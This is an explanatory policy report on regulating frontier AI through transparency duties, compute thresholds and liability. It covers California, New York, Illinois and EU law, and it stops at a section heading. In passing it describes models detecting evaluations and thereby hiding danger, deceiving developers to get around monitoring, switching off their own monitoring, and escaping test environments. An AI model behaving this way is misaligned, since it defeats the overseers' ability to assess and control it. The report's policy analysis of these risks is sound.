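# Transparency Duties, Compute Thresholds and Liability as Ways to Regulate Frontier AI

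## What the three tools are and why they are compared

Frontier AI regulation aims to limit severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have argued mainly over three tools. Transparency duties require developers to report what they know about the dangers of their models. Compute thresholds determine which developers the law covers, based on the amount of computing used to train their models. Liability makes developers pay when their models cause harm. Lawmakers can combine all three, as California's legislature did in the frontier AI bill it passed in 2024.

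### Frontier models and the harms in question

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing to produce and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build them in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek build them in China.

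A developer first trains a model by passing huge amounts of text, images and code through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again, using narrower data (fine-tuning) or rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists security measures, such as protecting the weights, in eight of them.

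The developer then tests the model, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues judged current testing methods to be ad hoc and at an early stage. They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so good test results may understate the danger.

Before a model's public release, the company's own staff may already be using it, for instance to write code or help build its successor. A government that watched only public releases would miss this stage. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

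Release can mean selling access while keeping the weights, publishing the weights for anyone to download, or something narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations, because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS argued that no authority could have compelled that decision. In June, however, the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos for people who are not US citizens.

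The US state laws aim at a narrow band of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
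- by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) had already singled out weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The American definitions do not cover biased hiring software, however much total harm it does.

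Experts disagree about how close such disasters are. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, some experts thought they were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm was possible within months. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

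### Two problems, and two moments to act

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, because they run the training and most of the tests, and outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to publish. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found their reporting too uneven to protect the public. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a warning, because suppressing independent research there weakened public policy and led to expensive litigation, though they are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Even if every developer is honest, officials who do not know what a model can do have little basis for choosing a rule.

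Developers also do not bear the full cost of the harm they might cause. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $50 million and remove a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster. The testing is worth $200 million to society, four times its cost. But if only a tenth of the loss would fall on the company, the testing is worth $20 million to the company, which then does better by skipping it. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on other people an externality.

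Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Even if the government were fully informed, a company could still gain by skimping on safety. A company that expected to pay for every death its model caused might still misjudge how dangerous the model is, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

Governments can regulate before harm occurs or after it. A building code applies beforehand and requires precautions whether or not the house would have fallen down without them. A lawsuit comes afterwards and influences conduct only because people expect it. Rules that apply before harm require officials to know which precautions are worth having, which is hard for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because officials who act early may entrench measures that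 do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rules that apply after harm avoid some of that guesswork, because a court can look at what happened and the developer, who knows the model best, chooses the precautions. The drawback is that someone has to suffer the harm first, and damages cannot undo deaths.

Some duties are partly reactive and partly preventive. A company that must report a dangerous incident within days is responding to that incident, but its report may help officials prevent another.

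### What each tool does

Transparency duties mostly apply before harm occurs, and they address the information problem. A developer may have to publish a safety framework (its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks) and a report with each new model, and tell a public authority about serious incidents. Whistleblower protection is also in this category, since employees may know things that the published documents leave out. A pure disclosure law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It relies on officials, customers, investors and the press to act on what they learn.

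A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Laws count it in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A threshold has no effect unless a duty is attached to it. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. However, compute is an input to the model and doesn't directly measure how dangerous the model is. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds of this general kind "often imperfect but necessary tools", and advised lawmakers to keep the power to change the metric as well as the figure.

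Liability addresses the externality by making developers pay for harm to others. Negligence covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. If a developer ran every sensible test and a terrorist still used its model to make a weapon, the developer would probably owe nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, it could owe the victims for their losses if a court found that the model had caused them. Under either rule, the threat of payment is supposed to influence how much the company spends on safety years before any harm occurs.

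Compute thresholds determine who is covered, transparency duties determine what developers must disclose, and liability determines who pays for harm, so most real laws combine them. SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties for violations. Those penalties punish noncompliance but do not compensate people injured by a model, so SB 53 relies heavily on thresholds and transparency duties and very little on liability. Debates about frontier AI law are largely about how much to rely on each tool.

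In the United States, the debate over these tools is also about whether the federal government or the states should decide. The Trump administration has pressed Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers burdensome, meaning that federal law would override them.

### From the 2023 executive order to the 2026 midterms

President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their training plans, how they secured their model weights and the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations until officials could set a better definition, and most of the state bills later borrowed that figure. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

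The EU had already enacted its AI Act in June 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail.

California's legislature tried a much stricter approach that August. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models above a compute threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties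 from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026, an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and a report of any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' computing. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute threshold.

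The liability provisions used the negligence standard of reasonable care. The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a civil penalty where a violation caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. The disclosure and liability provisions were therefore linked, because the protocol a developer had to publish could later become evidence against it.

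The technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied stringent standards even to basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

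The objection about size had some merit. Officials could revise the bill's compute threshold every year, but the $100 million cost floor was fixed in the statute, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train unless it was built from a covered one. But this objection cannot fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by training compute. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and no compulsory audit. Newsom did not specifically object to the shutdown or damages provisions in his veto message, though CSIS counts the shutdown rule among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the newer state bills it examined has revived that rule.

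After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead the study that became the California Report, and the legislature drew on it for SB 53. Newsom signed that law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315 is the first law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028.

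Federal policy stayed voluntary. After Mythos, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats also flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues thought the states might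 act faster than Congress.

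## The case for starting with transparency duties

California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier AI laws around transparency. Defenders of that choice argue that while officials know so little about frontier models, lawmakers should make developers share what they know before telling them what to do. They mostly do not claim that disclosure alone will prevent a catastrophe.

Bommasani and colleagues set out this view in the California Report of June 2025, under the motto "trust but verify". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) followed three weeks later with a proposal for states, Congress or an international body. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), John Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. In November, Singer, Ziosi and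 colleagues published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice.

Some of these documents share authors, so they are weaker evidence of broad support than their number suggests. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and the Carnegie guide. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the report, helped write the guide and has since joined Anthropic. Another of the guide's authors now works for the California office that receives developers' reports. Bailey's support is better evidence, because the American Enterprise Institute is a free-market think tank usually wary of regulation.

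Transparency duties were also easier to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that state bills that year focused on transparency partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, whose liability provisions the new bills avoided. The following May, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But a rule that the regulated companies welcome may require little of them.

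### Why the evidence dilemma favours disclosure

The argument starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Suppose a legislature had required every frontier model to pass a particular biology test before release. If models later learned to recognise the test, a pass would mean little, but developers would still have to run it and models that passed would still be legally considered safe. Anthropic warned that because evaluation methods go out of date within months, rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive".

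Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened, and do not conclude that officials should wait for a disaster. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that give officials better information for their next decision. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a policy of this kind. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions so that public bodies can check it.

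A mistaken disclosure rule also does less damage than a mistaken safety standard. A useless report wastes some staff time, but a law that requires the wrong safeguard may lead developers to neglect a better one. Disclosure rules add little cost for companies that already published safety frameworks voluntarily. In its response to a draft of the California Report, Anthropic called well-designed transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build evidence. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since its proposal closely resembled its existing practice and would mostly have burdened competitors that disclosed less.

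The argument for starting with transparency duties is weakest on timing. It holds only if officials get the information before harm occurs and can act on it, and a law that only requires disclosure gives them no power to stop a release.

### How disclosure is supposed to reduce risk

Supporters expect disclosure to work in four ways. First, it can turn a company's safety plan into a commitment the state can enforce. Before SB 53, a developer could promise to withhold any model that gave novices serious help with a pathogen, then release one anyway. A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks makes that a violation, and officials don't have to work out the right safeguard themselves. Anthropic also wanted a legal duty so that companies couldn't stop publishing their frameworks as their models became more powerful.

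Published test results let outsiders check a company's claims. If two developers report similar biological capabilities and only one of them restricts access, researchers and customers can ask the other why it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues found gaps in what developers disclose about training data, security practices, testing before release and the effects of their models after release. They recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test models and for employees who raise concerns. SB 53 protects the employees but not the researchers.

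Confidential reports can warn the government early. If three companies each caught a model switching off its own monitoring, each might dismiss the event as an oddity, but an office that received all three reports would see a pattern. A company that feared embarrassment or the loss of trade secrets might share such a report with officials even if it would never publish it.

Over time, lawmakers can also use the reports to decide which further rules are worth having. Some problems may not need a new law, because an existing regulator may already have the power to deal with them once it knows about them. In other cases, the reports could reveal that no agency has that power. Singer and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy in this way.

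### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which AGORA archives, creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. A large developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic had suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million as one possibility, so the law's heavier duties on large developers may reach fewer companies than this industry proposal would have.

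Only large developers must write and publish a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from internal use. The company must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

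Under that grace period, a developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 March, and announce the change on 31 March. An attentive reader might notice the change before then, because a separate document is due on the day of release.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic information that doesn't show whether the model is dangerous: a website and a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A large developer that used no outside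 evaluators can comply by saying so. In July 2025 the legislature added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but it removed that duty before final passage, as CSIS recorded.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misrepresenting how well they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

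Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of risks from models that they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, worried that companies would file these summaries as a formality even when nothing had changed, and that OES could miss real warnings among the paperwork unless it analysed the summaries properly.

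The incident-reporting duty applies to every frontier developer. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
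- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only event on this list that a developer must report before any harm occurs. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to death or injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The early-warning argument therefore depends heavily on the deception clause, the internal-use summaries and employees who speak up.

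SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish these employees for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. If the employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

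SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist, and an engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Unlike the rest of SB 53, the protection also covers catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's less powerful foundation models. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

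Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fines for them. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

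Even for large developers, the fine for each violation is small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in that category. In the earlier example, a company could save $50 million by skipping a month of tests. If its framework had promised those tests, a court would have to find at least 50 violations for the fines alone to cancel out the saving. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that used the broken promise as evidence, could cost the company far more than the fine.

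Much of the information will stay within government, because California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or employees' reports. SB 53 is supposed to supply evidence for later laws through annual reports and recommendations. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the developers and models covered.

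The statute is weaker on verification. OES reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 does not give it the power to inspect a developer, demand test data or repeat a test. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims, but they also say California still needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

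The amendments to New York's act replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define large developers and catastrophic risks in the same way as California's SB 53. The EU column below covers the voluntary Code of Practice and relies mainly on CSIS's comparison.

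| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements: 1 January 2027. Framework and audits: 1 January 2028 | Voluntary code under the AI Act of 2024 |
| Safety framework | Large developers, ten topics | Large developers, same topics "in detail" | Large developers, same topics as California | Yes, with a wider range of risks |
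| Report on each model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Risk assessment of the model |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | Depends on severity |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Depends on severity |
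| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Large developers disclose its extent | Same as California | Compulsory annual audit of large developers | Not required by the AI Act itself |

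New York and Illinois require much faster incident reports than California does. Their 72-hour clock can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait to report until its investigation is complete. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but all three states let developers file amended reports, which makes the shorter deadline easier to defend.

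New York's officials will also have more control over the system than California's. In California, a large developer can choose any reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, while in New York and Illinois the responsible agency must approve any departure from the three-month default. According to PolicyRisk, New York's new office can also make rules, such as requiring follow-up reports after an incident or making companies submit their safety frameworks. It could therefore correct a weak reporting form without waiting for the legislature. California's OES has no comparable power to add duties under SB 53.

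The New York Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and help pay the new office's administrative costs. Illinois has a similar filing duty. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This filing duty is closer to registration than anything in SB 53.

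All three laws allow for a future federal reporting system. If the state designates a federal rule as equivalent, a developer can follow that rule instead of the state's incident-reporting duty. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires the federal rule to include equivalent independent audits.

The scope of the EU's incident-reporting duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, is unclear even to specialists. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the uncertainty to a single definition and recommends a broader reading and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

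Secondary accounts of the American laws often get the details wrong. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says all frontier developers must run an internal whistleblower channel, but SB 53 requires this only of large ones. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but New York's act has no such section. CSIS notes that omission but contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's tiered deadlines, even though New York also has a 24-hour tier.

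### Whether the starting point is too low

SB 53 requires large developers to cover certain topics in their frameworks, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. This is the main objection of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law does not require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to mitigate it. That is correct, except where the developer has promised to do so. A developer must describe its approach to safeguards and then follow it, but it may describe very little.

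The duty to keep promises can reward companies for making vague ones. A company that promises to withhold a model until independent biologists have tested its filters risks a penalty if it releases the model early, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" can hardly break its word. New York reduces this problem somewhat by requiring a detailed description. California's Attorney General could argue that an empty framework is not a "compliant document", but no court has to accept that. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law.

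Some supporters favored transparency duties partly because they are flexible. When Anthropic explained its endorsement of SB 53, it praised the law for letting developers decide how to implement their safety measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to that freedom. The disagreement is partly about how much is known about which safeguards work. If nobody can yet say, detailed minimum standards could do harm. But some minimum standards need little new science, such as a rule against releasing a model while the developer's own assessment shows an unreasonable and unmitigated risk. SB 1047 contained a very similar rule.

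Defenders of SB 53 can fairly answer that they only ever called it a beginning. Singer and colleagues write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The law should then be judged partly by whether stricter rules follow when the evidence calls for them, and there are early signs that they might. Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement* reports that Anthropic, which had warned against rigid standards in 2025, later favoured binding audits before release and a government power to block a model.

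Governor Newsom has moved in the same direction. On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, he released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that he also wants wider incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The plan would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026).

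Newsom's change of position suggests that a light first law need not prevent a stricter one. It gives weaker support to the idea that mandatory disclosure will supply the evidence. The announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. SB 53 would not require a developer to report an escape that caused no harm, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

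## The case for using training compute to decide who is covered

Before lawmakers can make developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents, they have to say which developers they mean. Training compute lets them do this before any testing, because a developer can calculate it from its own plans before the model exists. A list of company names would soon go out of date. A law that covered "dangerous models" would be circular, because identifying those models requires testing, which is one of the duties the law is supposed to assign.

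*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the argument in detail. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) makes a similar case for a legal audience. Lennart Heim worked on both papers, so they do not count as independent support. But the second paper cites two companies that a threshold would probably cover. In May 2023, OpenAI proposed a capability or compute threshold as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

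### Why compute rather than test scores

Training compute roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because people rely on it more.

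Heim and Koessler admit that each step in this argument holds only loosely. Some abilities appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds prefer them to more accurate measures of risk because those measures arrive too late or are easier to manipulate. Suppose a law covered only models that scored above 60% on a virology test. A developer could train its model to do badly on that test without making it much worse at anything else. It could also escape a compute threshold by halving its training compute, but then the model would be worse at almost everything, and so less dangerous.

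Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute over time. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. A regulator has less reason to care about the difference, because a dangerous model can fall below the compute threshold either way.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan the run carefully and know roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. A law can therefore require strong security before there are any weights to steal.

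Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because no outside company keeps the records.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a low price for renting chips and left out staff and earlier experiments. They noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $35 million by the middle of 2026. A fixed threshold therefore gradually reaches smaller companies, even as better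 algorithms let some capable models stay below it.

### A first filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as compute should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or final decisions need better evidence. They would use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve the government's attention and to require companies to investigate them. They think evaluations of what a model can do, rather than its training compute, should then determine the safeguards. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want every threshold to come with a way of updating it.

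Other laws already use size to decide who is covered. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses to society. Any harm from a platform that large could be serious enough to justify a closer look, even though the number of users doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

The lightest duty a threshold can trigger is to notify the government that the model exists or soon will. President Biden's 2023 order went further by requiring reports on security and testing, and the EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautions based on compute alone, such as securing the weights, if the developer can drop those precautions once tests show they are unnecessary.

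A licensing law would forbid developers to train or release a model above the compute threshold without official permission. An authority could use compute to decide who must apply for a licence, then grant or refuse it based on test results. The filter argument does not support refusing a licence because of the compute figure itself.

California's SB 53 roughly follows the two-step design. Compute determines which models the law covers, and large developers then set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Heim and Koessler's scheme, by contrast, would allow officials to require particular safeguards.

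Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a small hiring model can discriminate and a small image model can infringe copyright. They also exclude criminal law and tort law, under which people sue for injuries, from the rules that should use compute. Pistillo and colleagues see a narrower use for compute in court, where a judge might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

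When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom complained that a law aimed at large models could give the public a false sense of security. Calling the threshold a filter only partly answers him, because the law may never require anyone to examine a dangerous model that falls below it. Covering a harmless model is a smaller error, since the developer only wastes some effort on tests.

### Calculating the number

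The European Commission (2025) gives developers two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines on the AI Act. One starts from the design of the model. For a standard large language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

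For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 36% of the US states' threshold of 10^26. EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but California law would not classify it as a frontier model. To exceed the US states' threshold without adding parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

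The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so their developers should count only the parameters each token uses.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 84 days to train the model in the example. An official who doubted the developer's figure from the first method could compare it with the figure from this one.

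The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. An error of that size does little damage when crossing the threshold leads to a notification and some tests, but it would be much harder to tolerate if crossing it meant a ban.

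### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. A model can still be exempt despite meeting these criteria, or covered despite missing them. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is exempt even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

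The heavier duties begin at 10^25. Article 51 presumes that a model above that figure has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the same figure in the text as of 27 July 2026.

A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, using, for example, actual or forecast test results. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept added safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because it regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

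The standard for an exemption changes with the technology. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2024, and its developer would have struggled to rebut the presumption. A developer that trained a similar model today would have a better case, even though the compute threshold has not changed.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The power to designate smaller models is the EU's answer to Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models, though it works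 only if someone notices the model.

### The American thresholds

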